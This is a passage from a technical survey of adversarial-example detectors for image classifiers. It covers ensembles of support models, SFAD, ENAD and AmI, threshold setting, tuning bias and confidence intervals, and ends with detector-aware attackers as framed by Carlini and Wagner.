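Feldsar and colleagues tested all 31 possible combinations of their five shallow models. They ranked them by a harmonic rate, which combines the TPR and FPR (both in per cent) into one number:

h = (1 + β²) × TPR × (100 − FPR) / (β² × TPR + 100 − FPR).

They set β to 1.5, which gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to catching attacks. A detector with a TPR of 75.5% and an FPR of 4.1% scores 88.5. With equal weights (β = 1), it would score 84.5.

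Combining models helped more when the best single model left more room for improvement. The middle column of the table below gives the best single model's lowest score across the three detection strategies. Fashion-MNIST, listed in the table, contains small greyscale images of clothing.

| Dataset | Best single model, at least | Largest gain from combining models |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.15 | 0.11 |
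| Fashion-MNIST | 89.98 | 2.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.69 | 10.50 |

The researchers tried each of their three strategies with two protected networks on MNIST and one on each of the other datasets, which gave twelve winning combinations. Nine of these used two shallow models, two used three, and one used a single model. Ten of the twelve included the SVM.

Some members of these combinations contributed very little. One winning combination on MNIST included a decision tree that voted to reject an image only if the distance between the tree's output and the network's exceeded 1.94, out of a maximum of 2. In another, the decision tree detected only 27% of attacks by itself. An ensemble can therefore have fewer useful members than its size suggests.

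Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, isolated the effect of the number of support models more carefully. They trained 1,025 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and training images but different random seeds. They attacked one network and used the others as support models. For each support model, they trained a small detector to tell clean images from adversarial ones using the 512 activations that feed that model's last layer. They averaged the detectors' outputs to get the final score.

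Averaging ten detectors can help even if they all receive the same information, so the researchers trained ten detectors on the activations of a single network as a control. The table shows the share of images that each arrangement correctly classified as clean or adversarial when training and testing used the same attack. Half of the images were clean, so guessing would score 50%.

| Attack | One network, one detector | One network, ten detectors | Ten networks, ten detectors |
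|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.0% | 83.6% | 89.2% |
| Basic iterative method | 78.8% | 80.5% | 86.4% |
| CW | 87.0% | 88.3% | 93.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the additional networks. For CW, moving from one network to ten cut the error rate from 13.0% to 6.3%, while additional detectors on the same network cut it only to 11.7%.

In a second experiment, Steinberg and Munro took one activation from each network and gave them all to a single detector. With 512 activations from 512 different networks, the detector was right on 86.8% of the FGSM test images, against 82.0% with 512 activations from one network. Using 1,024 networks raised the accuracy to 89.0%, about the same as using all the activations from ten networks. Variety among the networks helped, but ten networks gave most of the benefit with about a hundredth of the computation needed to run 1,024.

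Adding networks barely helped detectors trained on an unsuitable attack. When Steinberg and Munro trained on CW and tested on FGSM, accuracy was 60.0% with one network and 60.1% with ten. Detectors trained on the basic iterative method generalized much better, and their accuracy on CW rose from 77.0% to 84.0% with more networks. Steinberg and Munro cautioned that this might reflect their attack settings rather than a general advantage of the method.

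### Which architecture

The same experiment shows how many weaknesses networks share when they differ only in their random seed. The next table covers images that the attacked network classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy of the attacked network | Average accuracy of the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.1% | 61.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.6% | 41.1% |
| CW, high confidence | 0.1% | 5.9% |

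A new seed gave considerable protection against FGSM but almost none against CW. The researchers had set CW to push each image well past the boundary of the wrong class, which makes its examples transfer better. An attacker who does not know the support models can choose the same setting.

Yet their detectors did best on CW, the attack that transferred most. A vote on labels would probably have failed on CW, but a trained detector can still recognize unusual activations in a network that the attack has completely fooled. Low transfer is therefore essential for voting but less important for a detector that learns from activations, as long as the attacks it was trained on resemble the ones it must later detect.

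Using different kinds of model should reduce the overlap further, but the benefit also depends on the protected classifier. Feldsar and colleagues used the same five types of shallow model to protect two networks on MNIST, the relatively shallow convolutional network SimpleNet and the deeper DualPath.

| Strategy | TPR with SimpleNet | TPR with DualPath |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction Deviation | 91.4% | 98.5% |
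| Distance Deviation | 92.0% | 99.3% |
| Confidence Drop | 89.1% | 99.4% |

The FPR was between 2% and 6% in every case. The researchers suggested that SimpleNet may not differ enough from the shallow models, and that their method may suit deeper networks better. This explanation is plausible, but results from two networks on one easy dataset aren't enough to establish it. The adversarial examples also differed, because the researchers generated a new set against each network.

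A more recent design uses small neural networks as support models for a larger one. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) adapts a method that manufacturers use to find defective products. The teacher is the protected classifier, an 18-layer network called ResNet-18. Ten much smaller student networks learn to reproduce its internal features on clean images. The students should imitate the teacher well on images like their training images, but badly on adversarial ones.

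Let t be the teacher's features at one position in the image, s₁ to s_M the students' predictions of them, and s̄ the average prediction. The detector computes two quantities:

error = (1/M) Σₘ ‖sₘ − t‖²

spread = (1/M) Σₘ ‖sₘ − s̄‖²

It rescales the error and the spread by their typical values on clean images, adds them together and averages the result over the image. Suppose the teacher outputs 2.0 and three students predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The error is about 1.01 because all three miss the teacher's value, and the spread is less than 0.01 because they nearly agree with each other. If they predict 1, 2 and 3 instead, both quantities are 0.67. The error always equals the spread plus the squared distance between the teacher's output and the students' mean, so disagreement among the students counts in both terms of the score.

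Rojas gave the students a different architecture from the teacher's so that they would not also learn to imitate it on adversarial images. But the thesis presents this benefit as speculation and does not test students that share the teacher's architecture. It also uses ten students throughout, so its results can't show whether three would have been enough.

### Pixels, extracted features or activations

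The best input for a support model depends on how the detector uses that model's output. Feldsar and colleagues compared three inputs on Fashion-MNIST: raw pixels, a summary of edge directions, and the protected network's activations. Prediction Deviation, which compares labels, worked best with pixels and next best with edges. Most of the shallow models, except naive Bayes and the SVM, did notably worse with activations.

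The order reversed for Confidence Drop, which flags an image when a shallow model has low confidence in its prediction. Activations worked best, and the harmonic rate was below 50 with either of the other inputs. This is likely because a shallow model working from pixels also has low confidence on many clean images, so low confidence does little to distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. Distance Deviation depended less on the input, though the decision tree and naive Bayes did notably better with activations.

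A support model that takes pixels as input is independent of the protected network, but a simple model can use pixels only on simple images, so Feldsar and colleagues had to rely on activations for CIFAR-10. They tried to remove some of the attack's influence by keeping only the 16, 32 or 64 directions in which the activations vary most. Keeping 64 directions always improved the SVM's harmonic rate, but the filtering made some other models worse in certain settings.

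The student networks in the Rojas thesis avoid part of this problem. They learn to predict the teacher's activations from pixels, so an attack can't affect them just by corrupting those activations. But the activations get harder to predict as the images become more varied.

The results fit this explanation. Against PGD examples made without regard to the detector, the students did slightly better than LID and the Mahalanobis detector on MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector was clearly the best of the three. In a separate FGSM test on these two harder datasets, the average score became high enough to detect attacks only at budgets between 8/255 and 16/255, by which point the attack was already reducing the classifier's accuracy. Rojas thought larger students might narrow the gap but lacked the computing power to test this.

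### Training data and training for low transfer

A designer can also change the support models' training data. The student models in the Rojas thesis were trained only on clean images, although FGSM examples helped to select which version of each network to keep. Other designers train their models to have different weaknesses.

Adam and colleagues did this using gradients. An attack on one model follows that model's gradient, so it should do little to a second model whose gradient points in an unrelated direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

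cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ × ‖g₂‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two models' gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the gradients are (1, 1) for the first model and (1, −1) for the second. An FGSM attack on the first model raises both pixels by ε. This increases the first model's loss by about 2ε, but the effects of the two pixels on the second model's loss cancel out.

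Adam and colleagues trained eight pairs of LeNets to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular gradients. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. The attack budget was 1.0, far above the 0.3 typical for MNIST, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than either rate. They proposed using a perpendicular pair as a detector, with the second LeNet trained to make the same predictions as the first, but left open how to balance this goal against accuracy.

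Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, used adversarial examples directly. Every network in their ensemble trains on examples made against itself and against each of the others. With two networks, let x₁ and x₂ be the adversarial versions of image x made against networks 1 and 2. Network 1 then minimises

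L = C(x) + C(x₁) + λₚ × p × C(x₂) − λ_d × (1 − p) × H(x₂).

C is the network's classification loss, H is the entropy of its output (highest when all classes are equally likely), and p is the probability the network gives to the correct class of x₂. The first two terms train the network to classify the clean image and the attack on itself correctly. The other two train its response to an attack on its partner. If p is 0.9, the network mostly learns to keep giving the correct answer, while if p is 0.1, it mostly learns to be uncertain, so that it does not add a confident mistake to its partner's.

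The two λ values determine whether the ensemble is suited to robustness or detection. In robustness mode, both are 1. In detection mode, λₚ is 0 and λ_d is 5, so the networks are trained to give uncertain outputs on attacks against each other. The detector then rejects images for which the ensemble's average output has high entropy. With ten classes, a uniform output has an entropy of about 2.30, while an output with 0.99 on one class and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of about 0.08.

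The next table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The comparison ensembles used ordinary adversarial training, which trains the whole ensemble as a single model on attacks against it.

| Ensemble | Ordinary adversarial training | Robustness mode | Detection mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simple convolutional networks | 76.0% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| Three simple convolutional networks | 76.7% | 75.7% | 87.2% |
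| Two ResNets | 85.3% | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Three ResNets | 86.1% | 84.9% | 91.6% |

Robustness mode lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points and improved accuracy under AutoAttack in all four cases, from 25.5% to 31.9% for the three simple networks. The comparison probably understates the full loss, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy to begin with. Robustness mode also took about 1.7 times as long to train as the comparison ensembles.

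Detection mode was more accurate on clean images but less robust. With two simple networks, accuracy under AutoAttack was 29.2% when training ignored attacks on the partner network and 0.2% in detection mode. Almost all of the protection in detection mode therefore has to come from the entropy check, which had an AUROC of 0.934 against PGD at a budget of only 1/255 and did better at larger budgets. However, the attack was designed to cause errors, not to keep entropy low.

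Low transfer did not guarantee a robust ensemble either. Bui and colleagues measured how much more accurate each network was on attacks against its partner than on attacks against itself, then added the two differences, so a larger total means less transfer. The total was 59.3 percentage points for an earlier method that trains for diversity and 33.7 for robustness mode. But under a PGD attack on the whole ensemble, the earlier method's accuracy was 42.9%, compared with 45.5% for robustness mode. The earlier method's networks shared fewer weaknesses, but each was easier to fool by itself. The researchers concluded that an ensemble can't withstand white-box attacks unless its individual members can.

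### Results against an attacker who targets every model

Most of the detection rates above come from oblivious attacks. Steinberg and Munro attacked a network that was not among their support models, and the 70 examples that got past the triplet network came from an attack on LeNet alone. These results show how often errors coincide when the attacker isn't trying to make them coincide, so they leave open whether an attacker who tried could succeed.

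Gradients at right angles make accidental transfer unlikely, but they don't rule out a change that harms both models. In the two-pixel example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so an attack on the first model leaves the second unaffected. But an attacker who knows both gradients can raise the first pixel and leave the second unchanged, which increases both losses by about ε.

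Adam and colleagues saw this happen with another of their defences, which randomly switches noise-removing networks on and off inside LeNet. Each combination acts as a slightly different model. CW examples made against plain LeNet fooled the defended version 14% of the time. CW examples made against the defended version itself succeeded 98% of the time, because the attack could encounter all the combinations while searching for a suitable change. The researchers expected much deeper networks to make this search infeasible, but did not test any.

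Keeping the support models' parameters and training data secret may make the detector harder to evade. Feldsar and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the types and settings of the shallow support models but had to train copies on a similar set of images. Prediction Deviation still caught 74% of the resulting examples on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10. Without a test in which the attacker has exact copies, it's unclear how much of this resistance comes from secrecy rather than the models themselves.

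Rojas gave the attacker full access to the classifier, the students and the scoring rule. The attack used PGD to fool the classifier while keeping the anomaly score low, with an l∞ budget of 0.1 and twelve weightings of the two goals. The detector's threshold allowed a false positive rate of 10%. On MNIST, the attack failed against the students and all three rival detectors. On SVHN, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the students and almost always against the others. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it usually succeeded against every detector. The attack used only 20 steps and no restarts, so even the 20% on SVHN may underestimate how often a stronger attack would succeed.

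The thesis attributes the SVHN result to the students' input. LID and the Mahalanobis detector examine only the classifier's features, so an attacker can get past them by keeping those features close to normal. The students also react to changes in the pixels. This helps when an attacker needs a fairly large change to fool the classifier, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a change too small to disturb the students often fools the classifier.

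## Thresholds, coverage and other settings

After picking the support models, a designer still has to choose the detector's other settings. Some take effect during training, so changing them requires retraining the models. Others are cut-offs that the designer can change at any time. SFAD, the detector with four selection heads, has both kinds.

### Target coverage, penalty and selection threshold

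A selection head of the kind SFAD borrows from *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) has three settings: the target coverage c, the penalty λ and the selection threshold.

With a target coverage of c = 0.9, the head's average score on clean images can fall to 0.9 without penalty, whereas with c = 1 any score below 1 is penalized. A lower c therefore trains the head to give lower scores to difficult clean images.

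The penalty λ determines how strictly training enforces the target. If φ is the actual coverage, falling short of the target adds λ(c − φ)² to the loss. Suppose that giving up coverage reduces the prediction risk at a constant rate r. Training then settles where a further reduction in coverage would cost as much as it saves:

2λ(c − φ) = r, so c − φ = r / (2λ).

With r = 1, coverage is 1.6 percentage points below the target at λ = 32 and 12.5 points below it at λ = 4.

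After training, SelectiveNet answers if an image's selection score is above a threshold of 0.5 and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the average of these scores, which can be fractional, so it may differ from the share of images that the trained model accepts. If four images have selection scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.6, the coverage is 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 accepts all four, while a threshold of 0.9 accepts only three. Setting c to 0.9 therefore does not by itself make a detector reject 10% of clean images.

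Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Revisiting Model’s Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection*, give these values for SFAD:

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Target coverage c | 1 | 0.9 |
| Penalty λ | 32 | 32 |
| Selection threshold, three support models | 0.995 | 0.9 |
| Selection threshold, knowledge transfer classifier | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The high MNIST threshold makes sense because training with c = 1 pushes nearly all selection scores on clean images towards 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject almost nothing.

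The researchers call these cut-offs "coverage thresholds", which could also mean the share of clean images that each head should accept. That reading seems unlikely, because a head that accepted only 70% of clean images would make the FPR at least 30%, and SFAD's target is 10%. The researchers report results for only one choice of c and λ per dataset, so it isn't clear how much SFAD's performance depends on either.

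A designer can also choose a tolerable error rate first and derive the rejection rule from it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an earlier paper by Geifman and El-Yaniv, starts with a trained classifier and learns a rejection rule that keeps the error rate at a chosen level with high probability. This guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source as the images used to set the rule, which is no longer true when an attacker alters them.

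### One limit for all the checks

SFAD rejects an image that fails any one of its checks, so false positives from separate checks can add up. If a designer sets the four selection thresholds so that each head rejects 10% of clean images, the combined FPR can range from 10%, if the heads all reject the same images, to 40%, if they all reject different ones.

Giving each head a limit of 2.5% would guarantee a total of no more than 10%. But if the heads mostly reject the same images, the total will be well below 10%, and the detector will miss attacks it could have caught within the 10% limit. A joint threshold avoids this by accounting for the overlap.

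To set the thresholds, the designer runs a set of clean images through all four heads and ranks each head's scores from lowest to highest. An image's combined score is its lowest percentile on any head. For example, an image at the 40th, 3rd, 65th and 22nd percentiles has a combined score of 3. The designer then finds the cut-off that leaves a tenth of the clean images below it. If the cut-off is 4, each head's threshold is its own 4th percentile. Each head then rejects 4% of the clean images, but the four together reject 10% rather than 16% because some images are rejected by more than one head.

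The other checks have to fit within the same limit. If the disagreement check rejects 3% of clean images, for example, these count towards the 10% however the designer sets the thresholds. Unusually, Aldahdooh and colleagues find a confidence threshold for each of the four classifiers, then apply the highest to the knowledge transfer classifier. If its own threshold were 0.60 and the highest among the support models were 0.85, SFAD would use 0.85. This could make the confidence check much stricter than its designer intended, so it is important to measure the FPR of the whole detector.

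SFAD's measured FPR was 10.79% on MNIST and 10.90% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the intended maximum of 10%. If these figures cover all 10,000 test images in each dataset, an FPR of 10% would typically vary by only about 0.3 points by chance, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the excess. A threshold that barely keeps the FPR within a limit on one set of images often fails to do so on another, especially if the models were trained on the first set.

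Some newer detectors limit the false-alarm rate per batch instead of per image. *USAD*, a 2026 conference paper, builds on methods that compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones and test whether the two come from the same distribution. In these methods, a false alarm is a clean batch that the test flags, so a rate of 10% per batch is not comparable with a rate of 10% per image. An alarm also does not identify which images in the batch are adversarial.

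### Which parts of SFAD matter

SFAD's support models use four processing blocks to transform the activations they receive. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the activations, a sampling block enlarges them and averages them back down, a noise block adds slight random noise, and a bottleneck block applies three small convolutional layers. In an ablation, researchers remove components one at a time or in combination to see how much each contributes.

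The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10. An attacked image counts as a success if SFAD rejects it, or if SFAD accepts it and the protected classifier labels it correctly.

| Processing blocks | PGD, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 66.74% | 89.81% | 90.02% |
| All except sampling | 61.49% | 85.56% | 88.14% |
| All except noise | 52.68% | 91.27% | 88.63% |
| All except bottleneck | 13.42% | 88.26% | 89.26% |
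| All except autoencoder | 12.09% | 90.75% | 87.70% |
| Autoencoder only | 17.72% | 84.64% | 87.03% |
| Bottleneck only | 5.22% | 91.00% | 89.46% |
| None | 0.22% | 91.37% | 88.98% |
| No detector at all | 0.22% | 12.25% | 20.95% |

Without its processing blocks, SFAD scored 0.22% against PGD. This equals the accuracy of the protected classifier with no detector, so the selection heads and other checks added nothing against that attack. But this version did almost as well as the full one against CW and slightly better against FGSM.

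A designer who tested only on FGSM would have had good reason to remove all four blocks, because the detector would have become simpler and its score would have risen by about 1.6 points. However, it would also have lost its protection against PGD.

The autoencoder and bottleneck depend on each other. Used alone, the autoencoder raised the PGD score by 17.5 points and the bottleneck raised it by 5, but removing either from the full detector lowered the score by more than 53 points. Crediting either block with a fixed share of the total would therefore be misleading.

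On MNIST, the blocks mattered less and did not always help. Against PGD at ε = 0.1, the score was 98.40% with all four blocks and 99.35% with none. At ε = 0.4, it was 58.93% with all four and 43.80% with none.

Each result is a single value, with no estimate of how much it would vary if the researchers retrained the models. This variation is unlikely to explain differences of 50 points, but it could explain the differences of one or two points in the CW column.

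Aldahdooh and colleagues also varied how many of the protected classifier's layers feed the support models. On CIFAR-10, using two or three layers instead of just the last one improved the results against every attack they tried. On MNIST, the extra layers helped mainly against PGD at budgets of 0.2 and 0.4 and against two attacks that alter the image without using gradients. They suggest that earlier layers contain features that react to small changes. They chose three layers because an earlier detector had worked well with three, and they call finding the best combination of layers SFAD's main unsolved problem.

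The researchers tested lower FPRs only on MNIST. For most attacks, cutting the limit from 10% to 3% changed the results by at most 1.76 points, and cutting it to 2% changed them by at most 4 points. However, detection of PGD at budgets of 0.2 and 0.4 fell sharply at an FPR of 2%, which the researchers attribute to the selection check. It is hard to know whether SFAD would still detect attacks well at such a low limit on CIFAR-10, where clean images are harder to classify and so more likely to be mistaken for adversarial ones.

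### Tuning on the attack used in the test

ENAD combines three detectors using logistic regression, and several of its settings depend on examples of attacks. Craighero and colleagues used labelled validation images to choose the number of neighbours for LID, the size of the small input adjustment for the Mahalanobis detector, and two parameters for the one-class SVM. They then fitted the weights that combine the detectors' twelve scores.

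The table gives ENAD's AUROC first when they did all this on the attack in the test, then when they did it only on FGSM.

| Network and dataset | Basic iterative method | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.9996 → 0.996 | 0.894 → 0.827 | 0.915 → 0.884 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.995 → 0.603 | 0.831 → 0.792 | 0.922 → 0.847 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 0.996 → 0.975 | 0.960 → 0.886 | 0.992 → 0.922 |
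| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 → 0.995 | 0.929 → 0.857 | 0.965 → 0.946 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.993 → 0.967 | 0.863 → 0.833 | 0.941 → 0.915 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 0.986 → 0.934 | 0.962 → 0.690 | 0.946 → 0.817 |

The AUROC fell in all 18 cases. The median fall was about 0.045, but the largest was 0.39. The basic iterative method caused the worst failure but did little damage in most rows, so a user who knew only the higher figures could not have predicted which attack would be worst.

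The one-class SVM lost an average of 0.030 over the same 18 cases, compared with 0.078 for ENAD. ENAD has more settings to fit, which helped when it was tuned on the attack used in the test, but it also meant that more settings could be wrong for a different attack.

A likely explanation is that the most useful layers for detection differ between attacks. Craighero and colleagues found that the middle layers separated FGSM examples best, while the last layer seemed most important for the basic iterative method. For DeepFool and CW, the best layer varied between datasets. Weights fitted on FGSM will tend to favour the middle layers, even if other layers are better for detecting the next attack.

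More elaborate tuning does not necessarily help. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Craighero and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with AutoGluon, a program that automatically tries and combines many kinds of model. The AutoGluon version never outperformed ENAD, even when the attack was the same in training and testing.

### Settings and software in AmI

A recent re-examination of an older detector shows how much a single setting can change the results. AmI (*Attacks Meet Interpretability*), presented at NeurIPS 2018, protects a face recognition network. It finds "witness neurons", which respond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. It then copies the network, strengthening the witness neurons in the copy and weakening the others. If the copy and the original identify the face as different people, AmI flags the image as adversarial.

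The amount of strengthening depends on a parameter called β. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, give the formula for a witness neuron's new activation v′ as

v′ = 1.15v + (1 − e^(−(v − m)/(βσ))) × v,

where v is the old activation, m the minimum activation and σ the standard deviation of the witness neurons' activations. For a neuron three standard deviations above the minimum, the formula multiplies the activation by 1.20 when β is 60, by 1.46 when β is 8 and by 1.60 when β is 5. A smaller β therefore changes the copy more and makes it more likely to disagree with the original.

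The default β is 60. Ma and Ye could not reproduce AmI's published detection rates with this value, but they matched every one by choosing a different β for each attack. The patch and glasses attacks add a visible object to the image, and each comes in two versions.

| Attack | Published rate | Rate with β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, "first" version | 97% | 19% | 8 |
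| Patch, "next" version | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, "first" version | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, "next" version | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that AmI's results came from adjusting β. The evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it, because β can take any value and a search for one that gives a particular detection rate will often succeed. Either way, choosing β is a practical problem, because a deployed detector has to use one value, set before anyone knows which attack is coming.

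A more basic flaw in AmI's published rates is that its test set contained only adversarial examples. A program that flagged every image would have scored 100%. Ma and Ye's own results with the CW attack show why this matters. Ma and Ye divide the inputs by whether the original network still recognized the right person after the attack.

| | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in the results | 4,264 | 6,705 |
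| Still classified correctly | 4,251 | 5,385 |
| Flagged, among those classified correctly | 10 (0.2%) | 4,948 (92%) |
| Misclassified | 13 | 1,320 |
| Flagged, among those misclassified | 10 (77%) | 1,320 (100%) |

With β = 5, AmI flagged every input that fooled the network, but also 92% of those that didn't. The inputs that didn't fool it were failed attacks, not clean images, so 92% is not an ordinary false positive rate. Still, it gives little reason to expect that AmI would avoid flagging clean images at this setting.

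The two columns are not strictly comparable. β affects only the modified copy, so it should not change how many inputs fool the original network. The difference between 13 and 1,320 must come from the inputs or from how the researchers ran the attack.

Ma and Ye also found that AmI's results varied with the operating system and the deep learning framework (the software that runs the network). AmI detected none of four adversarial images on Linux with Caffe, two of four on a Mac with PyTorch and two of three on Windows with PyTorch. An altered image of one person fooled the original network on Linux and the Mac but not on Windows. The researchers suggest that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of the face recognition network differ in accuracy, which could explain some of the variation. The test used enough images to show that the software matters but too few to measure how much, and it did not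 include Caffe and PyTorch on the same operating system.

### How choosing the best configuration inflates its score

Even an honest search for good settings makes the winning configuration look better than it is. Suppose a detector with a true TPR of p faces n randomly chosen attacks. The measured TPR will vary from one sample of attacks to another, with a standard error of

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

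The standard error is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one. For a detection rate of p = 0.8 and a sample of n = 200 attacks, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. A detector with a true rate of 80% could easily score 77% or 83%.

Now suppose a designer tries 20 configurations, all with a true TPR of 80%, and keeps the one that scores highest. Some will have been lucky and some unlucky, and the designer always picks a lucky one. If their errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the largest of 20 errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. The winner's expected score is therefore

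80% + 1.87 × 2.8 points ≈ 85%.

The extra 5 points are tuning bias. They say nothing about how the winner will do on new attacks, against which its expected TPR is still 80%. The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations and shrinks as the validation set gets larger:

| Configurations tried | 200 attacks | 1,000 attacks | 5,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.5% | 80.7% |
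| 20 | 85.3% | 82.4% | 81.1% |
| 100 | 87.1% | 83.2% | 81.4% |

In practice, designers usually test all their configurations on the same validation attacks, which makes the errors move together. If the sample happens to contain many easy attacks, every configuration scores too high. This common error affects the winner's score, but it can't help one configuration beat another. Only the part of the error that differs between configurations creates tuning bias. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two configurations, the expected bias for 20 configurations is

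1.87 × SE × √(1 − ρ).

Suppose any two configurations give different verdicts on 5% of the attacks. At a TPR of 80%, the correlation ρ between their verdicts is then about 0.84, and the bias falls from 5.3 points to 2.1. If all the configurations caught exactly the same attacks, ρ would be 1 and the bias would be zero, although the shared score could still be wrong by several points.

The same reasoning applies to choosing support models. Feldsar and colleagues compared 31 combinations of shallow models using 300 adversarial images per attack. If all 31 combinations had a true TPR of 80% and independent errors, the best one would score almost 5 points too high by chance. The actual overestimate must be smaller, because many of the combinations shared models. Some combinations were also presumably better than others, in which case part of the winner's lead was real.

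### Separate data, repeated training and intervals

The standard remedy for tuning bias is to divide the data into three parts: a training set for fitting the models, a validation set for choosing the settings, and a test set used once to measure final performance. Because the test attacks play no part in choosing the settings, a validation score that was high by chance does not inflate the test score. Craighero and colleagues divided their data this way, so their high scores on known attacks do not simply reflect a lucky choice of settings. The scores still apply only to attacks like those used for tuning.

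The division should keep all versions of an image together. If the clean version of a photograph is in the training set and its adversarial version is in the test set, the detector is tested on an image nearly identical to one it was trained on. The test set also must not be used for later decisions. A designer who looks at the test results, changes a setting and tests again is using the test set for validation.

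Designers also need to set thresholds on clean images that the support models were not trained on. Support models usually agree with the protected classifier more often on their own training images than on new ones, so thresholds set on the training images tend to be too strict, and the FPR will be higher on new images.

Separate test data does not show how much a result depends on chance during training. Neural networks start from random weights and see their training images in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Suppose a designer trains the same detector with five seeds, tests each version on the same large set of attacks, and measures TPRs of 74%, 79%, 81%, 83% and 88%. The mean is 81% and the standard deviation is 5.1 points. A 95% confidence interval for the mean, adjusted for having only five runs, is about 75% to 87%.

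Adding more test images would barely narrow this interval, because most of the variation comes from training. Reporting only the run with 88% would bring back tuning bias, because the seed would become one more tuned setting.

The test set also adds uncertainty. If a single trained detector catches 160 of 200 attacks, the approximate 95% interval for its TPR is 80% plus or minus 5.5 points. With 2,000 attacks and the same TPR, the margin falls to 1.8 points. The simple formula for the standard error is unreliable for very small samples or rates near 0% or 100%. If a detector catches three attacks out of three, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but an exact calculation gives a 95% interval from 29% to 100%. The perfect score on three images that Ma and Ye report for AmI with β = 5 is therefore very weak evidence.

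A comparison between two detectors is more precise if both face the same attacks. Suppose that, out of 200 attacks, detector A catches 12 that B misses, B catches 4 that A misses, and they agree on the other 184. A's TPR is then 4 percentage points higher. If each detector had faced a separate sample of 200 attacks, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Sharing the attacks reduces the standard error to about 2 points, because the 184 on which the detectors agree no longer add noise. The lead is still only twice its standard error, so more attacks would be needed to be confident that A is better.

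## What the attacker knows about the detector

A large, separate test set makes a detection rate more precise, but the rate still applies only to attackers who know as much about the detector as the attacker in the test did. Several detectors catch nearly every attack designed without considering the detector, but almost none once the attacker takes it into account.

### Three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested detectors against three kinds of attacker:

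- An oblivious attacker (zero knowledge) attacks the protected classifier alone.
- A transfer-based attacker (limited knowledge) knows how the detector's designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, finds examples that get past the substitute, and relies on them getting past the real detector too.
- A fully informed attacker (perfect knowledge) has the detector's parameters and attacks it directly.

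A detector that does poorly against an oblivious attacker will also do poorly against a better-informed one, who could run the same attack. A good result against an oblivious attacker shows only that existing attacks leave a trace the detector picks up. It doesn't show whether an attack has to leave that trace.

A transfer-based test measures how much protection the designers get from keeping the trained detector secret. The result depends on how closely the attacker's substitute resembles the real detector, so a high detection rate may only mean that the substitute was a poor copy.

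If an attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeds, this proves the detector has a weakness, because anyone can check the examples the attack produced. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness, since a better-designed one might have succeeded. The detection rate measured in such a test is therefore an upper limit on the detector's rate against the best possible attack.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

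An oblivious attacker only has to fool the classifier while staying within the perturbation budget. A fully informed attacker must also keep the detector score s from exceeding the threshold τ:

s(x′) ≤ τ.

Having to evade the detector as well changes what a good adversarial example looks like. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier labels with abnormally high confidence, while CW images often lie abnormally close to a decision boundary, where a little noise can flip the label back. A detector can catch both kinds by checking for these abnormalities. But fooling the classifier requires neither abnormality, so an attacker who knows about the checks can aim for an image between the two extremes.

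The attacker also needs a single quantity to optimize. Carlini and Wagner combine the classifier and the detector into one imaginary classifier, G, with an extra class for "adversarial". Let Z₁ to Z_N be the protected classifier's logits, the raw class scores that it later converts into probabilities. Let D be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. Then

G(x)ᵢ = Zᵢ(x) for the N ordinary classes, and

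G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) × maxᵢ Zᵢ(x).

Suppose an altered picture of a cat has logits of 6 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 1 for "frog". If D is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 6 = 9, which beats 6, so G answers "adversarial". If D is −0.5, the extra class gets only 3 and G answers "dog". An ordinary attack that makes G answer "dog" has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector. (The construction assumes that the largest logit is positive.)

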